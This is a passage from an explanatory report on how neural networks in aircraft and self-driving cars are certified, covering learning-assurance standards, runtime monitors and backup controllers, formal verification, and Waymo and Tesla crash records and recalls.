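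Approval of a first neural-network traffic detector has slipped repeatedly. An early Daedalean roadmap scheduled its detector for certification to level C in 2023, and a landing system for an upgrade to level B in 2024 for direct control of the aircraft in an emergency. In October 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that EASA had a framework that would allow a first certification in 2025. By June 2025, the FAA and EASA were jointly reviewing two versions of the detector, one for aeroplanes and one for helicopters. AIN (2025) wrote that the agencies had completed two of four audits and that approval was expected by the end of the year.

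Approval had not come by October 2025, when the pilots' association AOPA wrote that nobody had yet certified a safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation. In January 2026 the aerospace company Destinus (2026) completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs and said the technology would serve defence as well as civil aircraft. Neither authority appears to have announced approval of the detector by early October 2026.

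EASA's recent approval of a runway overrun warning system for Embraer's E2 airliner does not show that the agency has certified a learned system. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, had suggested that such warning systems might be the first AI applications, ahead of traffic detection. But AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions only "predictive algorithms", which could equally describe conventional software.

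The delays mean that no one has yet shown that the full learning assurance process works on a perception system in service, even at level C. They do not show that learning assurance fails, since first applications of a new method are slow and a change of owner can disrupt any project.

### Cars and safety cases

The comparable document for carmakers is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a step short of a full international standard, and builds on two other standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough, such as when a camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing.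 Most mistakes by a trained network resemble the second kind. ISO/PAS 8800 guides developers from safety requirements for the AI component through data, design and testing to monitoring on the road, and they are expected to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It has no counterpart to the aviation draft's cut-off at level C, so the manufacturer must justify how much evidence is enough for a critical function.

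AMLAS, the *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, concentrates on that argument. Developers use it to build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The process has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage developers fill in a template that links a claim to its evidence. For the aircraft detector, the claim "the data are sufficient" would rest on narrower claims that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, each needing its own support. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest claim, for instance by asking why 69 images of gliders are enough, although the template provides no way to determine whether they are. DO-178C lacks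 such an explicit argument, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee behind ED-324 drew on AMLAS.

### The process and the finished model

The most important objection to the draft standard comes from the FAA, one of the authorities that would have to accept it. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 puts its emphasis on how developers work and too little on the model they deliver. It expects applicants to set requirements for six properties of the model and its data, and to show that the deployed system meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them:

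- **Precision:** how closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the data used to build it.
- **Behaviour:** what the model does inside its operational domain, and what it does outside.
- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of how wrong it will be in use.
- **Level of confidence:** a quantitative assessment of how good a calculated output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how far the output moves when the input changes. A detector whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.4 when the image brightens slightly is too sensitive to trust.
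- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

The objection is serious because following a good process guarantees less in machine learning than in ordinary programming. A programmer who follows DO-178C produces code that a reviewer can read and compare with its requirements. Two teams could follow the W-shaped process with the same images but start from different random weights, and end up with detectors that perform differently in low sun even though the teams' records look equally good.

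The committee's August 2025 slides provide material for a reply. System-level requirements cover performance and data quality as well as process, and SAE International and EUROCAE describe their approach as performance-based, with safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Developers must verify the trained model and then its embedded version, so they do examine the finished product. The restrictions to level C and to frozen models limit the harm if a flaw goes undetected. The FAA also already accepts a process standard for conventional software.

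This answers the objection that the draft ignores the model, but not the concern about how much to rely on the process. The slides also state that a deployed model is software, "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. For a detector that is allowed to miss 5 percent of aircraft, "correct" can only mean that the finished model's error stays within the agreed limit in operation. The FAA's list makes this claim explicit, but applicants who follow it face the same difficulty. They can measure precision on the images they have, but they have to estimate the expected error on images that nobody has taken yet, and the estimate is sound only if the test images resemble those future images.

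## The view that an untrusted network can be contained or verified

Some engineers would rather not depend on an estimate of how often a network will be wrong. They propose either letting a simpler, conventionally certified component override the network before it does harm, or proving mathematically what the network will do for every input in a stated range. Both proposals require engineers to specify exactly what counts as safe.

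### A backup that can take over

Overriding a controller during operation is called runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes four parts. A complex controller, such as a neural network, performs well but is unverified. A monitor checks whether the system is about to breach a safety limit. If so, a switch hands control to a backup controller simple enough to verify. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a predefined roll and pull-up.

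*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the command sent to the aircraft in state x is

u(x) = u_network(x) if φ(x) ∈ C, and u_backup(x) otherwise.

The state x includes altitude and speed, φ(x) is the predicted state one step later if the aircraft follows the network's output, and C is the safe set.

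The safe set can't simply be "every state above the minimum altitude", because the backup needs room to work. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 300 metres, and its backup takes one second to respond and then accelerates the aircraft upwards at 10 metres per second squared. At a descent rate of v metres per second, the aircraft loses v metres before the backup responds and another v²/20 while it levels off. The safe set is therefore

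altitude ≥ 300 + v + v²/20.

An aircraft descending at 60 metres per second needs 240 metres to level off, so the backup must take over by 540 metres to keep it from sinking below 300. If the monitor checks once a second, it leaves the network in control at 610 metres, because at the next check the aircraft will be at 550, still high enough for the backup to recover. At 550 metres, waiting another second would take the aircraft down to 490, which is too low, so the monitor switches to the backup and the aircraft levels off at 310. If the monitor waited until 300 metres to switch, the aircraft would sink to 60 metres before levelling off.

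A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can bring a system back to its target. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out that a network can be left in control only within the region that engineers have certified for the backup controller. A cautious proof certifies a small region, so the backup takes over more often than it needs to. For mobile robots that follow a path, their method constructs the region during operation to suit the circumstances and chooses among several backups. They report that the robots stayed safe under injected faults and with a network trained by imitation.

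Other variants relax the requirements on the backup or the network. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. They prove that this arrangement prevents collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks in control sometimes issue unsafe commands. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) retrain the network during operation to make it safer, and later return control to it. Such retraining would currently be hard to certify in aviation because the FAA limits initial approvals to networks with fixed weights.

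Containment could also lower the assurance level a network needs. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives an illustrative hazard analysis for a camera-based landing system. A wrong pitch angle is catastrophic and calls for level A, but the paper classes a missed runway as major, which calls for level C, and allows one failure in 10,000 approaches. The network does not operate the controls, and conventional safety layers monitor and limit its output. Level C is the highest level that the draft aviation standard ED-324 permits, so this design could make approval possible. But the classification holds only if those layers catch dangerous outputs.

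Someone must also set and justify the monitor's thresholds. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex as a complement to testing and verification, partly because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible. In its scheme, the monitor uses thresholds derived from testing and enforces safety constraints derived from verification.

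### Safety nets

Another way to contain a network is a safety net, which stores the correct answer for every input on which the network is known to be wrong. Researchers developed the idea for ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots or drones how to avoid a collision. ACAS X is meant to succeed TCAS, which large airliners must carry today. The designers of ACAS X calculate a score for every possible advisory in every situation and store the scores in a table. Even after they shrink it by a factor of about 180, the table for horizontal manoeuvres takes up more than two gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory.

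Julian (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained networks to approximate such a table and cut the storage by a factor of 1,000. The networks did well in simulation, but an approximation can still give the wrong advisory in some situations. In August 2026, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published a method for correcting these mistakes:

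1. Train a network on every entry in the table.
2. Run the trained network on all those entries and compare its advisories with the table's.
3. Store each entry that the network gets wrong, with the correct advisory, in a small table of exceptions.
4. In operation, round the measured situation to the nearest entry. If that entry is among the exceptions, use the stored advisory. Otherwise, use the network's.

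There is no separate test set, because the network has to memorise a known table and will never receive an input outside it. Overfitting, which would be a fault in an aircraft detector, is desirable here. The researchers built one system for turns and another for climbs and descents. The numbers of entries and exceptions below are calculated from the figures they report.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
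|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | about 2.2 million | about 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exception table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both systems would fit in the memory of current avionics. On a workstation, each advisory took less than a tenth of a millisecond, while ACAS X needs about one a second. Christensen and colleagues argue that the method meets several of EASA's learning assurance objectives by construction. For example, EASA asks for a bound on the generalisation gap, which is zero here because the developers have checked every permitted input.

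The guarantee depends on rounding each input to the nearest value in the table. The table for turns has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, about one every nine degrees. The combined system always matches the table at those values, but the guarantee does not show that the advisory for the nearest value is right for a bearing in between. The original ACAS X tables interpolate between entries instead. Damour and colleagues built an earlier safety net in 2021 that came closer to covering the values between entries. They divided a reduced version of the problem into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check the network throughout each box. If they could not confirm that the network agreed with the table throughout a box, they added that box to the exceptions.

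The memory savings may also shrink in a real system. Christensen and colleagues used simplified versions of ACAS X, and in the version for turns, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. They estimate that the full system for drones would have about 1.2 billion entries for each network, compared with 53,792 in their version. If the network still got 99.65 percent of them right, it would leave about 4.2 million exceptions. At the current 210 bytes each, these would take up almost 900 megabytes per network. Their proposed 13-byte format would reduce this to about 55 megabytes per network, but even the simplified system uses 40 networks.

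A safety net also needs a complete table of correct answers, which an aircraft detector doesn't have. Even a 100-by-100-pixel image with 256 levels of brightness has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, too many to list, let alone label. By contrast, the networks in ACAS X and the Collins cruise-level adviser imitate known calculations.

### Proving a property for a whole region

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs without listing them. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, define a property by a condition on the input and a condition on the output:

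for every input x in region X, the output f(x) satisfies condition Y.

A verification program tries to prove this. It may instead find a counterexample (an input in X whose output violates Y) or end without an answer.

The most common property for image networks is local robustness. It holds for an image x with the correct label y if

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, the network gives x′ the label y.

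Suppose the detector has correctly found an aircraft in an image, and ε is two steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Each of the 10,000 pixels can then take up to five values, giving up to 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images. A proof that the detector finds the aircraft in all of them rules out adversarial examples within that limit.

ReLU neurons make such proofs possible because, once it is known which neurons are on and which are off (outputting zero), the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. The proofs are laborious because different inputs in the region may switch on different neurons.

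A network with two neurons shows the problem. Let x be an aircraft's sideways drift from the runway centre line, from −1 on the far left to 1 on the far right. The network calculates the strength y of a steering correction:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b.

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Interval arithmetic works out the range of each quantity in turn. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. Because 2 is more than 1.5, this range neither proves nor refutes the property. The calculation does not take into account that a and b depend on the same x and can never both be 1.

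Splitting the region into two cases proves that the property holds throughout it. If x is zero or more, the second neuron is off and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron is off and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The smaller region from 0.2 to 0.6 needs no split, because b is always 0 there and the intervals alone show that y is at most 0.6.

If n neurons could each be on or off, there may be 2ⁿ cases to check. Incomplete methods avoid most of this work by calculating bounds, but may end without an answer. Complete methods split cases until they find a proof or a counterexample, which takes exponential time in the worst case. Many current programs combine the two and split only where their bounds are too loose.

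### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

The best-known test of formal verification in aviation used an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. Its developers replaced the two-gigabyte table with 45 networks that needed less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

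Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered this insufficient because a network accepts a continuous range of inputs and might fail between the tested points. They wrote a verification program, Reluplex, named after ReLU and the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture.

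Reluplex checks whether a network has a given property by searching for a counterexample. It starts with values that may violate some of the network's constraints, including the ReLU rule, and repairs the violations one at a time. If it has to repair the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into one case with the neuron on and another with it off. After it has split on about a tenth of the neurons, tighter bounds often determine whether the rest are on or off. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

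Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1; false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
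| The advice is consistent within a particular region, such as "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left (four properties) | 1 each | Proved |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

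The last counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. But they decided that the 35 failures of the second property were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the property as written had demanded more than the researchers needed. A certifier would have to look closely at such a decision, because it's easy to excuse a failure after seeing it.

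They also tested local robustness on one network, at five arbitrary inputs and with five limits on how much each input could change. At three of the inputs, the advisory stayed the same for every change up to 0.1, the largest limit they tried. At the other two, it stayed the same for changes up to 0.025 but not up to 0.05. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input. The researchers could prove robustness across all inputs only for small networks.

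The proofs have further limits. The 41 successful proofs of the first property took about 110 hours of computing in total, and proving one of the single-network properties took 50 hours. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues added checks to keep the rounding errors small, but acknowledged that the checks did not guarantee correct results.

The ten properties also do not show that two aircraft will avoid each other, because they concern single advisories, while an encounter consists of a series of advisories and the aircraft's response to each. Sasaki and colleagues, in a 2026 report on a competition for verifying control systems, distinguish such "open-loop" properties of a network from the "closed-loop" behaviour of the network and vehicle together. According to Christensen and colleagues, later work proved closed-loop properties for simplified versions of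 ACAS X, but a comparison of verification tools for this task found no tool that was both complete and able to handle large networks.

### How large a network can be

Verification programs have improved since 2017, and researchers compare them every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Wooding (2026) announced in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* that the organisers would present the latest results in Lisbon in July, but no full report appears to have come out by early October. The most recent report is *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

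The 2025 competition gave seven programs problems about networks with very different numbers of parameters, the weights and constants that training adjusts. The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 each, were among the smaller ones. The programs had 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, though some of these problems had originally taken days to solve. The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its inclusion does not mean that a program could prove everything about it. Some of the VGGNet16 problems allowed only one pixel to change, while others allowed changes to every pixel.

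The competition's designers shrank some modern networks so that verification programs could handle them. Two were vision transformers, a type of image network that is difficult to verify, with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. These classified about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly, and the problems allowed each pixel to change by only one step in 255. For another problem, programs had to determine whether at least one box from a reduced version of YOLO, a well-known object detector, would still identify the same object after small changes to a 52-by-52-pixel image. This comes close to what a certifier would want to know about the aircraft detector, but on a much smaller scale. The National Academies judged verification to be orders of magnitude behind the best perception models.

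The verification programs may also contain mistakes. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of problems with hidden counterexamples, designed to expose programs that wrongly report a proof. The competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one.

### Conditions that are hard to write down

Containment works best when a monitor can measure the dangerous condition directly. An aircraft can measure its altitude without using the network, and engineers know how much height it needs to pull up. No comparable measurement shows whether a pedestrian is ahead. To catch a pedestrian the network missed, the monitor would have to detect the pedestrian independently, and networks are used for this task because simple certified software can't do it reliably.

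*Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, 2020) describes the difficulty of monitoring a neural network in a design for landing an aircraft by camera. During the approach, the monitors have to guard against false detections, because the most dangerous mistake is to take a motorway for a runway. Close to the ground, they have to guard against missed detections, because the most dangerous mistake is to overlook an obstacle on the runway. The researchers, several of whom worked for the aircraft maker Saab, expected both the network and its monitors to be extremely difficult to design, and concluded that only the most valuable uses of neural networks in critical systems would justify the effort.

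Proponents of this view suggest using several monitors that work in different ways, along with different types of sensor, such as ordinary and infrared cameras. This can help even if no single monitor is reliable, because a laser sensor can detect something solid ahead without identifying it. But the monitors must fail independently, and heavy snow or fog can affect several sensors at once. The system must also act on the monitors' warnings. In the Cruise crash with a bus, the laser readings were correct, but the software rejected them.

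Proofs about pixels have a similar problem. A typical robustness proof covers changes of one or two steps out of 255, but fog might brighten a dark pixel by 80. Engineers can't solve this by making ε larger. If a distant aircraft is only 20 steps darker than the sky, a region that allows changes of 20 steps also contains an image of empty sky, and no correct detector could report an aircraft in both. A proof about images close to a known car also may not cover a new kind of vehicle at all. Durand and colleagues object that most verification methods deal with noise in individual pixels and miss changes to the whole scene, such as its brightness or scale. They treat the network as a black box and estimate its failure rate from samples of its operational domain, which doesn't provide the certainty of a proof.

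Engineers can still prove properties of a network by connecting it to a generative model, a network that produces images, and verifying the two as one. The proof then covers a range of values for a few scene settings instead of for thousands of separate pixels. One problem in VNN-COMP 2025 uses a generator with five inputs, one for the distance to a vehicle ahead and four that control the surroundings. The task is to prove that a second network, given the generated image, estimates a distance close to the one set in the generator. In another problem, a network uses generated camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. In principle, engineers could add a setting for fog and prove that a detector works up to a certain fog density.

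The National Academies consider this approach promising for changes such as weather, under stated assumptions about the environment. The main assumption is that the generator can produce every relevant image that a real camera might record. The generator is a trained network, so engineers would need evidence that the detector responds to its fog as it would to real fog. The proof also does not cover any new kind of vehicle that the generator has never produced.

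## The view that scale and operating experience will settle the matter

Engineers who contain or verify a network must first write down what counts as safe. Developers of self-driving cars often rely on operating experience instead. They expect a network trained on enough driving to handle most of what happens on roads, and they check this by counting how often the cars hurt people over millions of miles. The count includes harm from flaws that nobody thought to look for, and developers can make it without understanding the network's weights.

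Tesla has used this argument with European regulators. In *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for exemptions from driver-assistance rules, the company calls its network's way of choosing a path "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" and offers collision statistics to support approval. The robotaxi company Waymo is more cautious. It uses a safety case to decide whether each software release is safe enough, and later checks that decision against the crash record. It also cites a RAND Corporation study which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

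### Driving models improve with data and computing

Waymo's researchers have studied whether driving models improve predictably as they grow. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 networks, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each network received the last five seconds of a traffic scene and predicted how eight road users would move over the next eleven. The loss fell along a curve of the form

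L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞,

where C is the amount of computation in training, a and b are constants that fit the results, and L∞ is a floor. Because b is negative, more computation brings the loss closer to the floor, but by smaller and smaller steps. If b were −0.1, to take an invented value, ten times as much computation would remove about 21 percent of the loss above the floor. Halving it would take about a thousand times as much.

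Such a curve lets a developer estimate how much better a larger model will perform before training it. It also helps the developer divide a computing budget between model size and data. The best driving model for a given amount of computation was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which leaves more of the budget for data. The researchers suspect that driving models need the extra data to learn uncommon situations.

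A lower loss is useful only if the car drives better, so the researchers adapted the networks to steer a simulated car through 30-second scenarios. They counted a scenario as failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Failures fell as training computation rose, again towards a floor. Earlier studies had often found that better prediction did not lead to better driving, so this result counts in favour of scaling.

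This result shows little about injuries, however, because cars that drove too slowly were counted as failures along with cars that crashed. The networks also received positions and speeds from Waymo's perception system instead of camera images. If that system had missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian would have been absent from the planner's input, and scaling up the planner could not have corrected the omission. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about the aircraft detector's problem, which lies in perception.

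The researchers also do not know what causes the floor in the loss. Possible causes include the unpredictability of other people, too little data, overlapping examples, and information lost between perception and planning. More computation alone would not remove any of these.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes they had with the number it would expect from average human drivers driving the same distance in the same places.

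| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo reported the reductions. The counts are calculated from its published figures, and the intervals come from a standard calculation that treats the human crash rate as exact, so they account for chance in the number of Waymo crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark.

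Waymo builds that benchmark from police records and mileage estimates for human drivers in the same areas, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. Its own crashes come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, and are counted regardless of fault. Waymo gives more weight in the benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts usually have more crashes. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of them are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury crashes or crashes that deploy airbags, and it does not directly adjust for the time of day.

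Waymo's researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed papers. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles, so most of the current record has accumulated since. The reported reduction in injury crashes has barely changed as mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crash types across operators, cites a reduction of 80 percent at 7.1 million miles, and Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives 79 percent at 56.7 million.

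In July 2026, an outside group, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar result after examining about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reported 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that drivers must report to police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, than for human drivers. The overall reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, while the rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain the San Francisco figure. Because the institute studied the same fleet, its work is better seen as a check on Waymo's analysis than as evidence from separate operating experience.

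The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 it would expect from human drivers. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 88 and 169. Other drivers probably caused many of Waymo's 88, since the IIHS researchers found that its cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did.

Average drivers are an easy standard partly because they include drunk people and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, therefore also compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 90 percent lower than those for the newer cars and 92 percent lower than those for all cars, so the age of the comparison cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

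### Tesla's figures

Tesla has far more miles, but most come from a product that requires a person to watch the road and intervene. According to Electrek, Elon Musk said in January 2026 that the company needed about 10 billion miles of driving data to achieve safe driving without supervision, after earlier suggesting that 6 billion would be enough. Neither number is a safety argument unless someone shows what improves at that distance and by how much.

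Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged and one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, an eightfold difference. But Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reported one per 2.2 million miles for people driving Teslas by hand with the active safety features on. The advantage over that group is about 2.4 times, so much of the eightfold difference comes from the cars and their owners.

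Even the smaller advantage is hard to interpret, because drivers may switch the system on when the driving is easy. Tesla separates its results by type of road but acknowledges that it does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the situation was. It calls the results observational associations.

The American average is also uncertain. Tesla estimates it from a government sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed, but detects its own cars' collisions electronically. The government data do not separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does, so the company uses the split from its own manually driven cars. The safety researcher Philip Koopman dismissed an earlier version of the report as "marketing puffery", and in *New Tesla FSD safety data* he also points to the age of the average American car.

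Tesla's figures cannot be compared with Waymo's. When a Tesla driver takes the wheel and prevents a crash that the network would have had on its own, the figures record no crash. They may show that a person and the system together drive more safely than a person alone, but they do not show how safe the network would be without the person.

### School buses, dark streets and closed lanes

Waymo's fleet has also produced failures that barely show up in its injury statistics. In Atlanta and Austin, its robotaxis drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The company finished installing new software on 17 November 2025 and then issued a formal recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA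 opened a recall query* reports that most of the reported incidents had occurred after the fix.

This shows that the fault persisted after the company knew about it and had tried to correct it, so the examples from operating experience weren't enough to fix it. It doesn't rule out that the software improved, since the period after the fix was long, the fleet may have driven more miles, and people may have reported more once they knew what to look for.

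A crash count is a poor guide here, since Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions with the school buses. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses a week and behaves correctly at 99 percent of them. It would still pass ten a week illegally, but if no child happened to be crossing, the injury rate would not change. Average performance over all driving can be excellent while performance in one dangerous situation remains unacceptable.

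Another limit is that cars running the same software can all fail in the same conditions, whereas human drivers vary. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. Stopping is often safe for a single car, but less so when many stop at once and block a street that an ambulance needs.

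An empty Waymo robotaxi entered a flooded road in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. The software had detected the water and slowed the car, but did not stop it. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions the same day and later recalled 3,791 vehicles, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports. Shared software can put the same defect in every vehicle, and regulators estimated that all of the recalled vehicles had this one. But it also let the company restrict them all within hours, which nobody can do with human drivers.

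Freeway construction zones proved harder for Waymo's cars, which drove into them six times in Phoenix and seven times around San Francisco in April and May 2026. According to the recall notice quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the software sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. More training images might help with the first problem, but the second is a fault in how the car weighs one danger against another.

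In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited three cars that had entered construction zones near Burlingame and one that had tried to pass a police car slowing the traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles in the latter at 4,488.

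Some incidents are harder to count for or against the cars. In January a robotaxi in Santa Monica hit and slightly injured a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports Waymo's claims that the car braked from 17 miles per hour to less than six before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. NHTSA opened an investigation.

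### Deaths, new software and remote staff

Minor crashes are common enough for a fleet to measure their rate, but the most severe crashes are too rare. The 95 percent reduction in serious crashes is based on three events, and Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone. Proving a low fatality rate would take an enormous number of miles, even if nobody died.

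Aviation's targets are even further away. At an assumed average of 15 miles per hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to about 18 million hours, with one serious crash every six million hours. Level A allows about one catastrophic failure every billion hours. The two rates measure different things, since Waymo's crashes include those that other drivers caused. But a record that makes a strong case for replacing human drivers would still fall far short of what is needed to certify a level A function.

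The miles were also driven by many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because dividing them by version would leave too few crashes in each group, and it points out that researchers do the same for other safety technology. The pooled record is reasonable evidence of the service's effect on road safety so far, but weaker evidence about the next release, since an update can introduce new errors.

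Driving conditions matter as much as versions. None of the cities in the comparison has appreciable snowfall, so the injury record doesn't show how safely the cars drive in snow. It also excludes freeways, where Waymo had trouble with construction zones. The record could therefore stay excellent while Waymo expanded to roads the record doesn't cover.

The remote workers who advise the cars also contribute to the results, and Waymo says they have helped it expand safely. An outside audit found that the cars still qualify as autonomous by industry standards. But certification would have to cover the staff, their workload and their connection to the cars, because the record reflects how they all perform together, and the network might do worse without remote advice.

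An aircraft detector that only draws markers for a pilot could build up a similar record at little risk. Its makers could count how often it missed aircraft that the pilot or another sensor had found. If they later let it steer, that record would still be useful, but they could not tell from it whether the detector would turn its own aircraft in time, or what would happen when it reported something that wasn't there.

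## Does performance on test data carry over to operation?

Aviation authorities have to decide whether to approve a product before it enters service and has a crash record, so they rely mostly on tests with data developers have collected. Suppose the aircraft detector misses 5 percent of the aircraft in its test images. Whether it will also miss about 5 percent in flight depends on how its developers chose that detector, how often they used the test images, and how closely those images resemble what the camera will record in service.

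### Simple and flexible models

The traditional worry is overfitting. Imagine fitting a curve to ten noisy measurements. A straight line may miss a real bend in the data. A polynomial with ten coefficients passes through every point, but it has fitted the noise as well and may swing wildly between the points. When errors are squared, the expected error on new data splits into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise.

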